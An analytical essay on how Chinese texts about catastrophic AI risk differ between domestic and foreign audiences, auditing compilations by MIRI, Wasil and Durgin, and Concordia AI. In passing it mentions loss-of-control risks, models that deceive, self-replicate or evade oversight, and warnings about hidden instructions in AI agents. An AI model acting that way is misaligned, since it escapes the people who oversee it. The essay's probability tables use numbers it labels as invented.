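# Chinese Texts on AI Risk for Domestic and Foreign Audiences

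## How Chinese official texts differ by audience, and what a text can prove

Since 2023 Chinese leaders, ministries, newspapers and scientists have often written and spoken about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They addressed some of this to foreigners, in United Nations speeches, at summits and in English-language releases, and the rest to their own officials and public, mostly in Chinese, through Communist Party documents and the Party press. Researchers abroad read this material to judge whether Beijing could be a partner against catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or human extinction, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Several engagement-oriented reports, which present Chinese concern about AI risk as a basis for cooperation, argue that Beijing could be such a partner.

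Those reports may rest on texts that Chinese officials wrote for foreigners, so they are worth checking against texts written for Chinese readers. A government that wants to look responsible abroad has a reason to sound worried about AI whether or not it is. It has less reason, though still some, to pretend to be worried when addressing its own officials. The comparison takes some preparation, because a columnist's opinion and a Party decision can appear on the same page of the same newspaper.

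### Insiders and outsiders

The Party's propaganda officials work under a principle called *neiwai youbie* (内外有别), "inside and outside are different". Lyhne-Gold's *External Propaganda*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Party terms, traces the principle to the years after 1949, when officials held that foreign and Chinese audiences were fundamentally unalike and that messages for foreigners had to suit their cultures, habits and languages. The two kinds of propaganda were easy to keep apart at first, since domestic radio reached only domestic listeners. According to the security company Recorded Future (2022), which draws on the scholar Anne-Marie Brady, the Party's Propaganda Department mainly handled the domestic side and a separate Office for External Propaganda the foreign side, until the department absorbed the office in 2014. *China's External Propaganda Activities*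 (2026), an excerpt from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2023 report to the US Congress, describes influence over foreign opinion as a matter of regime survival for Party leaders.

How far does the content actually differ? Two studies of other subjects give answers of rather different size.

The starker one is Brookings' *China as a 'cyber great power'* (2021), in which Rush Doshi and his co-authors compared what Chinese officials and companies told foreigners about information technology with what they told each other. The phrase "cyber great power" is in the title of almost every major speech on telecommunications and networks that Xi Jinping, China's top leader, gave to domestic audiences after 2014, but Foreign Ministry spokespeople used it only once in six years. Officials urged foreigners to trust the market and buy from Huawei, the telecoms company, while Xi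 warned domestic audiences that the market could not supply core technologies and that dependence on foreign ones was a hidden danger. One weakness of the study is that part of its "domestic voice" comes from academics and company people, who do not set policy.

*The Use of 'So-called' as a Propaganda Device in China* (Lim and Dukalskis, 2025) examines some 45,000 articles from 2003 to 2022 in which Xinhua, the state news agency, used "so-called" in English or its equivalent in Chinese. Lim and Dukalskis trained a classifier to identify the sneering uses, then sorted those by topic. Xinhua attacked much the same things in both languages: challenges to Chinese sovereignty and, increasingly, the United States as a rival system. But the emphasis differed. Cooperation was the second-ranked topic in English, while the Chinese articles focused more on discrediting American foreign policy. In a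 sample of 2021 articles on Xinjiang, the English ones mostly responded to foreign criticism, while the Chinese ones reported press conferences and official tours. Only some of the Chinese articles had an English counterpart, which was often framed differently.

Neither study is about AI risk, and Lim and Dukalskis looked only at what Xinhua wanted to discredit. Still, their result suggests that officials will vary what they mention and how often, more than they will tell domestic and foreign audiences opposite stories. This is harder to detect because nobody has to lie. For example, an official could warn of runaway AI in Geneva and talk only about growth in Beijing without contradicting themselves.

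### Who publishes what, and who stands behind it

Seven channels carry most of the relevant texts.

| Channel | Who runs it | Main readers | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People's Daily* | Party Central Committee | Officials, Party members, the public | Highest in the press for editorials and "commentator" articles; much lower for signed pieces |
| *Qiushi* | Party Central Committee | Officials and Party theorists | High for leaders' speeches; otherwise depends on the byline |
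| *PLA Daily* | Political leadership of the armed forces | Officers and soldiers | Editorials represent the paper, at least a step below *People's Daily* |
| Xinhua | State Council (the cabinet) | Everyone, in Chinese and foreign languages | High for official documents and readouts; low for its own commentary |
| Foreign Ministry releases | Foreign Ministry | Foreign governments and press | High; a ministry statement outranks a spokesperson's reply |
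| *China Daily* | Party Propaganda Department | Foreigners, in English | Conveys the official line; does not set it |
| *Global Times*, English edition | *People's Daily* | Foreigners | Not authoritative |

(A readout is a government's official summary of a meeting or speech.)

According to Lyhne-Gold, the Party launched *China Daily* in 1981, in the style of a Western newspaper, to carry official views to readers abroad. Foreign journalists like to quote *Global Times* because it reacts fast and is blunt, and headlines then attribute its opinions to "China". The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) reports the view of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that the paper is a commercial vehicle and nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense, although *People's Daily* owns it. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports*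 gives an example from a visit to Beijing by Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state. *Global Times* attacked Clinton while a vice foreign minister took a softer tone, and press coverage made much of the attack even though the vice minister outranked the newspaper.

Miller holds that a text's authority depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. An authoritative text is one that the Party or state leadership issues as its own position, rather than an expert's or journalist's view. Collective Party decisions rank highest: Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of Central Committee meetings. Wang explains why in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND. A drafting committee spends about a year on a Congress report and takes in several thousand suggested revisions, so the final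 wording records what the leadership could agree on. Speeches by individual leaders rank by office. Godwin and Miller, in their study for *China Strategic Perspectives* (2013), put the Party general secretary first, then the rest of the Politburo and the vice premiers, then ministers and heads of Central Committee departments, then provincial chiefs. Within *People's Daily*, editorials outrank commentator articles, and both represent the Central Committee.

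Scholars disagree about the level below that, the commentaries *People's Daily* prints under pen names that are puns on the office behind them. The best known, Zhong Sheng, sounds like "voice of the centre" or "voice of China" and comments on foreign affairs. Wang treats these pieces as authoritative, if often alarmist. Swaine called them quasi-authoritative in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (2012), but later classed them as, at best, a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source. A cautious reader would rank a pen-name article a little above a signed one and well below an editorial.

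Signed articles and talks by experts come last, and a large share of Chinese warnings about AI are of this kind. The author's position does add some weight. Wang gives the case of Qu Qingshan, who headed the Central Committee's Party history office when he published an article on Xi's "Chinese Dream" under his own name in the *Beijing Daily*. Qu was influential, and top leaders may well have agreed with him, but no institution had endorsed the article. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts have considerable room to speak their minds while top-level policy is unsettled. It adds that many AI scientists' warnings come from Chinese-language talks to Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad, so they are unlikely to be meant to fool foreigners. The essay concedes that some experts may speak up mainly to join a global group of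 farsighted technologists. Either way, such talks are decent evidence about the scientists but reveal little about the Politburo.

Treating texts of different ranks as equal can badly mislead a reader. When Swaine surveyed Chinese reactions to the US military and diplomatic "pivot" to Asia, he found about a hundred non-authoritative articles and only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative ones. Within that handful, the statements from the foreign and defence ministries were mostly muted and sometimes conciliatory. The Zhong Sheng columns and the non-authoritative articles were generally more openly critical of the United States, so a reader who went by volume would have got the leadership's public position wrong.

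Counting words inside one document is no better. Analysts emphasized that "security" appears 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, but Wang argues that such counts are weak evidence of priorities. Whether other officials repeat a phrase is better evidence. Party leaders agree privately on fixed phrases, called *tifa* (提法), and lower officials then repeat them word for word to show support. The leadership has probably adopted a phrase about AI risk as its line if the phrase spreads through ministries and provincial newspapers, but probably not if it appears only in one speech abroad.

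### Sorting a text by audience

Four questions are enough to classify almost any text:

1. Who issued it?
2. Whom did the issuer address?
3. In which language did it first appear?
4. Did the issuer, or the official media, reissue it for the other audience?

The answer to the first question determines the text's authority, and the answers to the other three determine its audience. A foreign-facing text, such as a UN speech, is meant primarily for people outside China. A domestic-facing text is meant primarily for Chinese officials, Party members or the Chinese public, and is normally in Chinese only. A dual-audience text, such as a bilingual policy framework or a summit speech that the Chinese press prints in full, is meant for both audiences.

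A text's language can be a misleading guide to its audience. When a Foreign Ministry spokesperson answers foreign reporters in Chinese, the answer is still foreign-facing. When a Washington think tank translates a Chinese white paper into English, the paper remains domestic-facing, because its authors wrote it for Chinese readers and did not choose to show it to anyone else. Official translations are different. Godwin and Miller treat leaders' statements in the Chinese media as authoritative both in Chinese and in Beijing's own translations, because officials have vetted the wording. They advise caution with versions that appear only in the foreign press.

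Many of the most quoted texts on AI address both domestic and foreign audiences, partly because the internet weakened the old separation between domestic and foreign channels. The Party responded with what it calls "media convergence", which the Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2023) describes as the integration of internal and external propaganda and of the means to spread both. There is also a political reason. Lim and Dukalskis, drawing on earlier scholarship, note that propagandists have to stay consistent with the Party line at home and remain credible abroad, and a single text for everyone is the easiest way to do both. Even pen-name columns can address both audiences. The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* finds Zhong Sheng commentaries from 2025 that cite American experts and American economic history against US tariffs, partly to sway debate in the United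 States. When Xi spoke at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he was "addressing both the nation and the world", according to the China analyst Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Forum* on the event.

A text for both Chinese and foreign readers is hard to interpret as evidence. When *People's Daily* prints a summit speech, Chinese officials read its warning about AI, but the editors may have printed the speech to show the leader's standing abroad rather than to convey the warning. A better test is whether a later Party document or ministry order, written only for Chinese readers, repeats the warning and requires someone to act on it.

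### Three words with several meanings

Three common Chinese words make it hard to tell whether a text is warning about catastrophic AI risk or something else. The Decoding China Project's *Decoding China Dictionary* (2025), compiled by a group of China specialists, addresses the broader problem of how key terms of international relations are understood.

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". "AI *anquan*" can refer to a model that behaves reliably, a network that resists hackers, a chatbot that avoids forbidden political content, or the security of the state. An English translator has to pick one word, so an official English version may seem to be about AI safety when a Chinese official would understand the original more broadly. The same ambiguity affects the dispute over what "AI safety" means in Chinese companies' pledges. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), Arcesati and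 Creemers read four translated domestic texts and found that the security of online information and networks was among the main concerns. Creemers concluded that managing risk took priority particularly when it involved undesirable content or national security. Four documents are a small sample, and the discussion has changed since then.

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is a common term in Chinese AI policy. Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The last sense is an old one. In the speeches that Brookings collected, Chinese leaders call for "independent and controllable" networks, meaning networks free of foreign suppliers. A call for "controllable AI" may therefore concern machines that humans can switch off, or chips whose supply the US government cannot cut off.

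*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is also ambiguous, though less obviously. In discussions of catastrophic risk it refers to AI systems acting in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Chinese speakers also use the word about epidemics, prices, crowds and cars, and even about AI it can mean something less drastic. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, said at a conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. According to Logogram's report of the speech, he meant the unreliability of present-day neural networks, not a superintelligence escaping its makers, and he named deepfake fraud as a current danger.

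The remedy proposed in a text is usually the best guide to what officials mean by the word. If they call for filtering content, they mean information security. If they call for shutdown mechanisms or tests of whether a model evades oversight, they mean something close to what AI safety researchers outside China would mean. If they propose no remedy, the text may not show which meaning they intend.

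### How much one text should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese leaders are worried about catastrophic AI risk. How far should one warning shift that view? Nobody has measured the real numbers, so the following example uses invented ones to show how the reasoning works.

In a hypothetical set of 200 leaderships, 100 are worried about AI risk and 100 are not. At a foreign summit, a worried leadership gives a warning with probability 0.9. An unworried one does so with probability 0.7, because a warning is easy to give and looks responsible. That makes 160 warnings, 90 of them from worried leaderships. Hearing a warning therefore raises the probability that a leadership is worried only from 50% to about 56%.

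If a worried leadership has a 50% chance of giving a warning at a closed Party meeting with a published summary, and an unworried one has a 10% chance, then 100 leaderships of each kind would give 60 warnings. Worried leaderships would give 50 of those, or about 83%. Silence at the meeting is also informative. It would occur in 50 of the worried cases and 90 of the unworried ones, so about 36% of silent leaderships would be worried.

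| What the reader sees (invented numbers) | Probability if worried | Probability if not | Chance that leaders are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning at a foreign summit | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Warning at a Party meeting | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Silence at a Party meeting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Warning abroad, silence at home | 0.45 | 0.63 | 42% |

The ratio between the two probabilities in each row determines how much the evidence should change a reader's estimate. The summit warning is only slightly more likely if leaders are worried than if they are not, so it is weak evidence that they are. The last row, which assumes that the two events are independent given what leaders believe, bears directly on engagement-oriented reports. Someone who reads only the summit speech would put the probability that leaders are worried at 56%, but also knowing that the Party meeting passed over the subject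 would lower that to 42%, below the starting point.

Ten speeches with the same sentence are worth little more as evidence than one, because Chinese officials repeat agreed formulas as a matter of discipline. If ten summit warnings were independent evidence, they would raise a reader's confidence to about 92%.

### Objections, and what stays out of sight

The most obvious objection is that domestic texts are propaganda too. The Party itself calls its media a "mouthpiece" (喉舌, literally "throat and tongue"), and the China Media Project points out that it doesn't mean this as an insult. Lim and Dukalskis cite some scholars who argue that much domestic propaganda is meant to display the Party's dominance and hardly meant to persuade anyone. A warning about AI in the Party press might serve to justify tighter control of technology companies later, and an official who repeats it may only be showing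 loyalty.

The objection seriously weakens the example. Suppose an unworried leadership would issue a warning at a Party meeting with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. The probability that the leadership is worried then drops from 83% to 56%, the same as for the summit speech, so the domestic text is no longer better evidence. There is some reason to think an unworried leadership would rarely put such a warning in an authoritative Party document, because these documents also serve as instructions. As Wang describes, lower-level Party committees have to study the leadership's decisions in groups, and Party rules provide for checks that the Party's other regulations and policy documents agree with them. A leader who put an imaginary danger into such a document, rather than a newspaper column, would set a large bureaucracy to work on it, possibly at the expense of an industry he wants to grow.

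Some texts for foreign audiences are also credible because China would lose something by issuing them insincerely. Godwin and Miller traced China's public warnings to Vietnam in 1978 and 1979. In a *People's Daily* editorial on December 25, 1978, China told Hanoi that it had gone far enough and should not complain later of having had no clear warning. Chinese forces attacked on February 17, 1979. The warning accurately indicated what Beijing was prepared to do, even though it was addressed to a foreign government, because Chinese leaders wanted Hanoi to believe them and would have lost credibility by bluffing. An AI commitment could be credible for the same reason. Suppose worried leaders would accept foreign inspection of their AI laboratories with probability 0.3 and unworried ones with probability 0.05 (these numbers are also invented). Acceptance would then raise a reader's estimate that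 the leaders are worried from 50% to about 86%, higher than the Party meeting did. Audience is therefore an imperfect proxy for how much China would lose by making a statement insincerely. For most summit statements on AI, it would lose little. The incentive to make them may even be growing. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed in the DigiChina forum that, as Chinese models catch up with American ones, China's leaders gain more from showing foreigners that they share their concerns.

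The last difficulty has no remedy. Wang distinguishes three systems through which the Party moves information: classified documents, internal ones (*neibu*, 内部) that circulate to limited lists of officials, and open ones (*gongkai*, 公开). Officials argue in the internal system and publish the result in the open one. Everything a foreign reader can compare, domestic-facing texts included, comes from the open system, after the argument is over. Silence in *People's Daily* about human extinction fits a leadership that has never given it a thought. It fits equally well with a fierce internal dispute that has not ended, or with an order to editors to leave a sensitive subject alone. (That is why the example gave even a worried leadership only a 0.5 chance of a warning at home.)

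Outsiders see only a small part of what the Party's top leaders hear and read. For Politburo study sessions, scholars from state institutions prepare a lecture, which the leaders then discuss. The Party releases a summary but does not publish the lecture or the research reports that the same scholars write for the leadership.

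## Two compilations of Chinese statements on AI risk, and the sources they cite

Few people abroad read the Chinese press. Many rely on compilations of quotations, so what they learn depends largely on the compiler's choice of sources. Two short compilations, from 2024 and 2026, differ in this choice. One draws mostly on what Chinese officials and scientists told foreigners, and the other mostly on what they told Chinese readers.

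The more recent compilation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic and wants governments to agree to halt its development. Such an agreement would need China's participation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page memo of statements by Chinese officials and scientists, with 18 footnotes in the July 2026 version. MIRI says the memo is meant to show a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI" and does not present it as a survey of Chinese opinion.

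### MIRI's 18 footnotes

A source audit counts a report's citations by issuer, intended audience, and language. This audit uses each statement's original audience, so the 2017 national AI plan counts as domestic-facing even though MIRI cites an English translation.

| Original audience and speaker | Footnotes | Number | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese; government | 1 | 1 | 2017 national AI plan |
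| Probably Chinese; expert | 16 | 1 | Interview with Zeng Yi, March 2024 |
| Chinese and foreign; government | 2, 6 | 2 | Speeches by Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai |
| Foreign; government | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | Davos speech, Xi–Biden meeting, UN speech, two Foreign Ministry texts, Bletchley Declaration |
| Foreign; expert | 13, 14, 15, 17, 18 | 5 | Zeng's UN briefing, two open letters, a panel in Washington, an article in English |
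| Unclear | 10, 12 | 2 | A Chinese AI safety body's "About Us" page, a warning by the computer scientist Andrew Yao |
| Not a Chinese statement | 11 | 1 | An American study of that safety body |

Only one footnote in MIRI's memo leads to a government document for Chinese readers, a 2017 plan. MIRI doesn't quote the plan and uses it only to support the memo's opening sentence, that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least that year. The memo therefore doesn't quote any Chinese official speaking only to a Chinese audience.

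MIRI gives every source an English title, and for three statements by top leaders it cites American or British media: C-SPAN for Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos, Politico for Xi's meeting with President Biden, and Reuters for Li Qiang. The expert half of the memo also relies heavily on Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Five of the nine non-government footnotes concern him, and two of those only record that he signed open letters by American organisations.

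The two Foreign Ministry texts and the UN speech also exist in Chinese, so they could arguably be classed as dual-audience. They count as foreign-facing here because they were addressed to other governments.

The safety body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the American think tank whose study MIRI cites, CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Chinese institutions launched it at an AI summit in France. The launch suggests that CnAISDA is meant partly for foreigners, but its "About Us" page is for anyone who visits the site. For Yao's statement, MIRI cites a report in the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, and does not mention where he spoke.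 If both sources were meant for domestic readers, the domestic total would rise from two to four of 18, and only one of those four would be a government document.

### The Zeng Yi interview

Some of the memo's most vivid language comes from the March 2024 interview, in which Zeng said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and that many people expect it to compete with humans for resources. MIRI introduces the source only as "an interview".

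The footnote leads to *Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety*, a website run by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and promotes international cooperation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* describes the site as a collection of translated writings on AI risk by Zeng and other leading Chinese thinkers. Zeng therefore probably gave the interview in Chinese to a Chinese outlet, though the outlet is still unknown.

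Another possible source of MIRI's quotation is an English-language interview with Zeng that CGTN (2024), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, published on March 5, 2024. In it he discussed AI as a tool, as a "quasi-member" of society and as an enemy of humans. The theme is similar, but nothing connects the interview to the quotation, and Concordia would not have needed to translate an English text. Zeng had also used the ant comparison by 2023, in a text from the same Concordia page.

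If the interview was Chinese, it is MIRI's best evidence that someone was giving Chinese readers the same warning as foreigners, though it gives one scientist's opinion, not the government's. The memo lists the interview beside Zeng's UN briefing without distinguishing their audiences, so its readers have no way of noticing that Chinese readers may have been given the same warning.

### What MIRI added and removed

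One of the 17 footnotes in MIRI's April 2026 version concerned domestic policy. It quoted a 2024 article in *The Economist* about the "third plenum" of July 2024, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee. According to the article, the plenum's official report listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters and, for the first time, called for monitoring AI safety. The July memo leaves this footnote out and adds Xi's WAIC speech and the Washington panel, bringing the total to 18.

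MIRI gives no reason for the change. It may, understandably, have preferred Xi's own words to a magazine's interpretation of a Party document. But the plenum document was the only authoritative domestic text about AI risk in the memo, and it outranks the speech that MIRI added.

The April version used *The Economist* badly. The magazine took the passage to be about AI's potential to endanger humans and called it Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took such fears seriously. MIRI's readers could not check this interpretation against the Chinese wording, in which *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Citing the Party document directly would have let them do so.

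MIRI revised the memo again on October 13, 2026. The July version said that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", although it quoted him only as urging measures to "forestall loss of control". The October version drops the paraphrase and keeps the quotation. It also changes the founding date of CnAISDA from June 2025, the month of Carnegie's study, to February 2025.

The largest change is a nineteenth footnote, which cites the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, published the framework. In September 2026 TC260 wrote that AI showed a trend toward recursive self-improvement and that its development might outrun human control. Chinese companies have to work with TC260's standards, so its view of the risks matters more to domestic policy than a speech at Davos. MIRI could have found more evidence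 of this kind. In the same month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. The memo still doesn't mention the plenum.

### A keyword search from 2024

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) examined how experts and officials in each country describe extreme risks from advanced AI. For China, they searched in Chinese, starting with 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They found further keywords in the results, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They prioritized government officials and people at leading academic institutions who regularly advise the government. They used existing English translations where they could, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated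 the rest.

The paper has 12 Chinese quotations. Eight come from texts apparently meant for Chinese readers: three from a TC260 standard for generative AI services and five from scholars and other experts. The other four come from one foreign-facing document, the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023.

The two-thirds figure is rough. One of the eight domestic quotations, by Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, may come from his 2022 speech at the Wuzhen Internet Conference, which would make its audience partly foreign. Wasil and Durgin also list eight quotations from joint statements involving both Americans and Chinese. Counting those as Chinese statements would reduce the domestic share to eight of 20. The 12 quotations come from seven documents, six of them probably aimed at domestic audiences, so counting documents instead of quotations would raise the domestic share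 to six of seven.

The topics are unevenly divided between the two audiences. All seven quotations under "safety and security" come from domestic-facing texts. Of the five under "international cooperation", four come from the Foreign Ministry's initiative and one from Zhang Bo. The paper gives fair evidence that some Chinese experts warned Chinese readers about advanced AI, but almost none that officials were urging cooperation on it when addressing their own public.

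Even the official domestic evidence is thin. In one of the three TC260 quotations, the committee tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, self-replicate or self-modify. The other two are about illegal or "unhealthy" information and content that violates socialist values. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #12* that the standard, like most Chinese AI regulation at the time, mainly served social stability and content moderation. It also noted that the testing requirements did not yet cover loss of control or biological misuse. In their own summary, Wasil and Durgin likewise attribute the worry about unhealthy content to government officials, and the worry about existential risk to an "influential minority" of scholars.

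The preference for existing translations probably affected the results too. Four of the five expert quotations come from Concordia's website, including one of Zeng's remarks about ants. Concordia set up the site to translate writings about AI risk, so a compiler who uses it can choose only from what Concordia selected. MIRI took its Zeng interview from the same page, so the ants' appearance in both compilations shows that Zeng likes the image but doesn't independently confirm anything else.

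Wasil and Durgin warned in 2024 that the discussion could change fast, and it has. They noted, for instance, that China had not announced plans for an AI safety institute, but CnAISDA followed in February 2025. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had since risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, though the government was still undecided about it. Wasil and Durgin's paper covers what was in print by 2024 and is not a reliable source for Beijing's current position.

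### What favourable quotations can prove

Both compilations include only statements that fit their topic. MIRI looked for statements expressing a desire to coordinate, while Wasil and Durgin looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks. Wasil and Durgin say they did not try to describe the debate over whether those risks are real.

A list like this can refute a claim that something does not exist. Logogram quotes Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, who told a US congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risks in China. Even one genuine Chinese article on the subject would count against that, and Wasil and Durgin cite several.

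Readers can't tell from such a list how common or how important the concern is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese officials and prominent experts make 1,000 public statements about AI in a year, of which 100 are warnings if concern about catastrophe is widespread and 20 if it is rare. A compiler who wants a dozen warnings can find them either way and will produce much the same memo. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that concern was widespread should still think so after reading the memo.

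A random sample of 20 of the 1,000 statements would contain at least one warning about 88% of the time if concern is widespread, and about a third of the time if it is rare. Because the sample could turn out either way, it is informative: finding a warning would raise the reader's estimate of the probability that concern is widespread to about 72%, and finding none would lower it to about 15%.

A search for favourable statements can miss evidence of China's domestic priorities. During the annual legislative session in March 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a press briefing that AI's brakes should be checked before setting off, and called for human control. According to Concordia, the government's main report to the same session promoted AI applications and did not mention AGI or large models, and the session as a whole sent no strong signal on AI safety. A compiler collecting warnings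 would quote Wang and not the report, although the report is the better evidence. Such a compiler can also miss experts who have given no warnings. Beijing's city government set up an AI advisory committee of at least seven experts that month, and Concordia noted that only one of them, Zeng Yi, had publicly expressed major concerns about frontier AI.

Diplomatic statements are direct evidence of a desire to coordinate, which is what MIRI actually claims. When the premier proposes a global framework to foreign delegates, he is taking a step toward coordination, and other governments can take up the proposal or cite it to Beijing later. It is less clear what they would coordinate on. Of the seven official entries in the July memo, only Xi's WAIC speech and Ambassador Zhang Jun's UN speech mention humans losing control of AI. Li Qiang's sentence, as MIRI quotes it, mentions no danger.

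MIRI's selection also obscures China's conditions. Concordia reports that in the same UN speech, Zhang accused a "certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development. At his 2024 briefing, Wang Yi complained that American technology restrictions weakened humanity's ability to deal with risks. Wasil and Durgin do quote China's demands for shared AI knowledge and open-source technology. An American official who had only MIRI's memo would know that Beijing wants to talk about AI, but might not expect the Chinese side to raise export controls.

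The selection of sources can also make readers too sceptical. The Chinese-language talks in Logogram's essay suggest that the Chinese discuss these risks among themselves as well as in front of foreigners, but a reader of MIRI's memo could miss this because it cites few domestic sources. The three scientists the essay covers, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, do not appear in the memo. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which MIRI cites only for Zeng's signature.

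Short quotations can also make an argument look better than it is. The line Wasil and Durgin quote about an "intelligence explosion" with catastrophic results by default comes from a 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote. Logogram read the whole paper and found it rambling and in places confused. For example, the paper calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AI human values, then a paragraph later calls the same approach extremely difficult.

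Statements for foreigners sometimes reach Chinese readers. US Senator Bernie Sanders held the Washington panel mentioned in MIRI's memo on Capitol Hill on April 29, 2026. China-US Focus reports that Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, joined by video to discuss runaway AI with two American colleagues. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a prominent Chinese commentary on the event ran on several websites. It stressed Sanders's fears of extinction and his ideas for a treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear deals.

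## The Chinese-language documents behind Concordia AI's and Carnegie's reports

Both compilations rely on organisations whose staff read Chinese policy documents professionally. Wasil and Durgin took most of their expert quotations from Concordia AI, and MIRI cites the Carnegie Endowment. Concordia and Carnegie have mostly used domestic documents rather than what Beijing tells foreigners. If they had relied on the latter, much of the English-language picture of Chinese concern about AI would be suspect. But the domestic documents they use come from a fairly narrow part of the Chinese state, which is a different problem.

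### What Concordia AI reports

Concordia writes in English for readers abroad. Its main publication is a recurring report, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose latest edition came out on July 14, 2026. Ng, who works at Concordia, based the talk *AI Policy in China* on an earlier edition. According to Ng, the report covers government policy, technical research, China's international positions, expert and public opinion, and company practice. Ng arranges the policy material by how binding it is, from regulations down to voluntary standards.

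Much of the evidence in Concordia's 107-slide report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) does not concern officials. Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier (most advanced) AI over the previous six months, and named 11 research groups that had written a substantial share of them. This count measures what laboratories work on, which may not be what the government cares about. The executive summary's evidence about the government includes diplomatic steps such as signing the Bletchley Declaration and issuing a joint statement with France, so someone who read only the summary might suspect Concordia of MIRI's habit.

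Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, gives a better idea of the organization's sources. It has separate headings for domestic and international AI governance. It lists Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 Davos speech under "international", with links to English and Chinese versions. Issue #20 lists the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI under "domestic".

This sample contains 12 texts and statements from Party or state bodies that Concordia covered in 2025 and 2026. They come from issues #19, #20, #23, #24 and #26 of *AI Safety in China* and a later issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The sample is not random, and it leaves out statements by experts and companies.

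| Text | Issue | First audience | What Concordia reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding Xuexiang's Davos speech | #19 | Foreign | Stresses cooperation on AI safety |
| Public-safety and emergency plans | #19 | Chinese | Mention AI safety |
| Plans for national AI standards | #19 | Chinese | Refer explicitly to frontier risks |
| Politburo study session | #20 | Chinese | First dedicated AI meeting since 2018 |
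| Xi's remarks on AI to President Trump | #23 | Foreign | Good prospects for cooperation, no details |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | #23 | Chinese | No new legal requirements |
| Standard for AI emergencies | #23 | Chinese | Barely mentions frontier risks |
| White paper on arms control | #24 | Both | Flags AI and dual-use chemicals, but no other AI weapons or cyber misuse |
| Report by a state think tank | #24 | Chinese | Ranks loss of control a medium-to-low priority |
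| Warning from the cybersecurity emergency team | #26 | Chinese | Hidden instructions and malicious plugins |
| Guidance from the Ministry of State Security | #26 | Chinese | Spread of misinformation |
| Standards report on AI agents | Later issue | Chinese | Mostly near-term faults, some measures for human control |

Nine of the 12 documents are domestic-facing, so it is inaccurate to accuse the reports of relying on foreign-facing texts. But few of the nine have much to do with catastrophic AI risk, and only the standards plans and the think tank's report plainly discuss frontier or loss-of-control risks. Concordia sees "some concern" about human control in the report on agents, which lists limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The documents are mainly about ordinary failures, such as leaked data.

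The report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is the most useful item in the table. CAICT acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape control but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. An institution that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to add the ranking, so CAICT apparently weighed the risk against others and decided that it could wait.

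Concordia therefore reports evidence that weakens the case that China is concerned about AI risk. Sceptics can also use its work. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, cites the 2025 edition's account of enforcement while arguing that Chinese regulators lose their independence when political priorities change.

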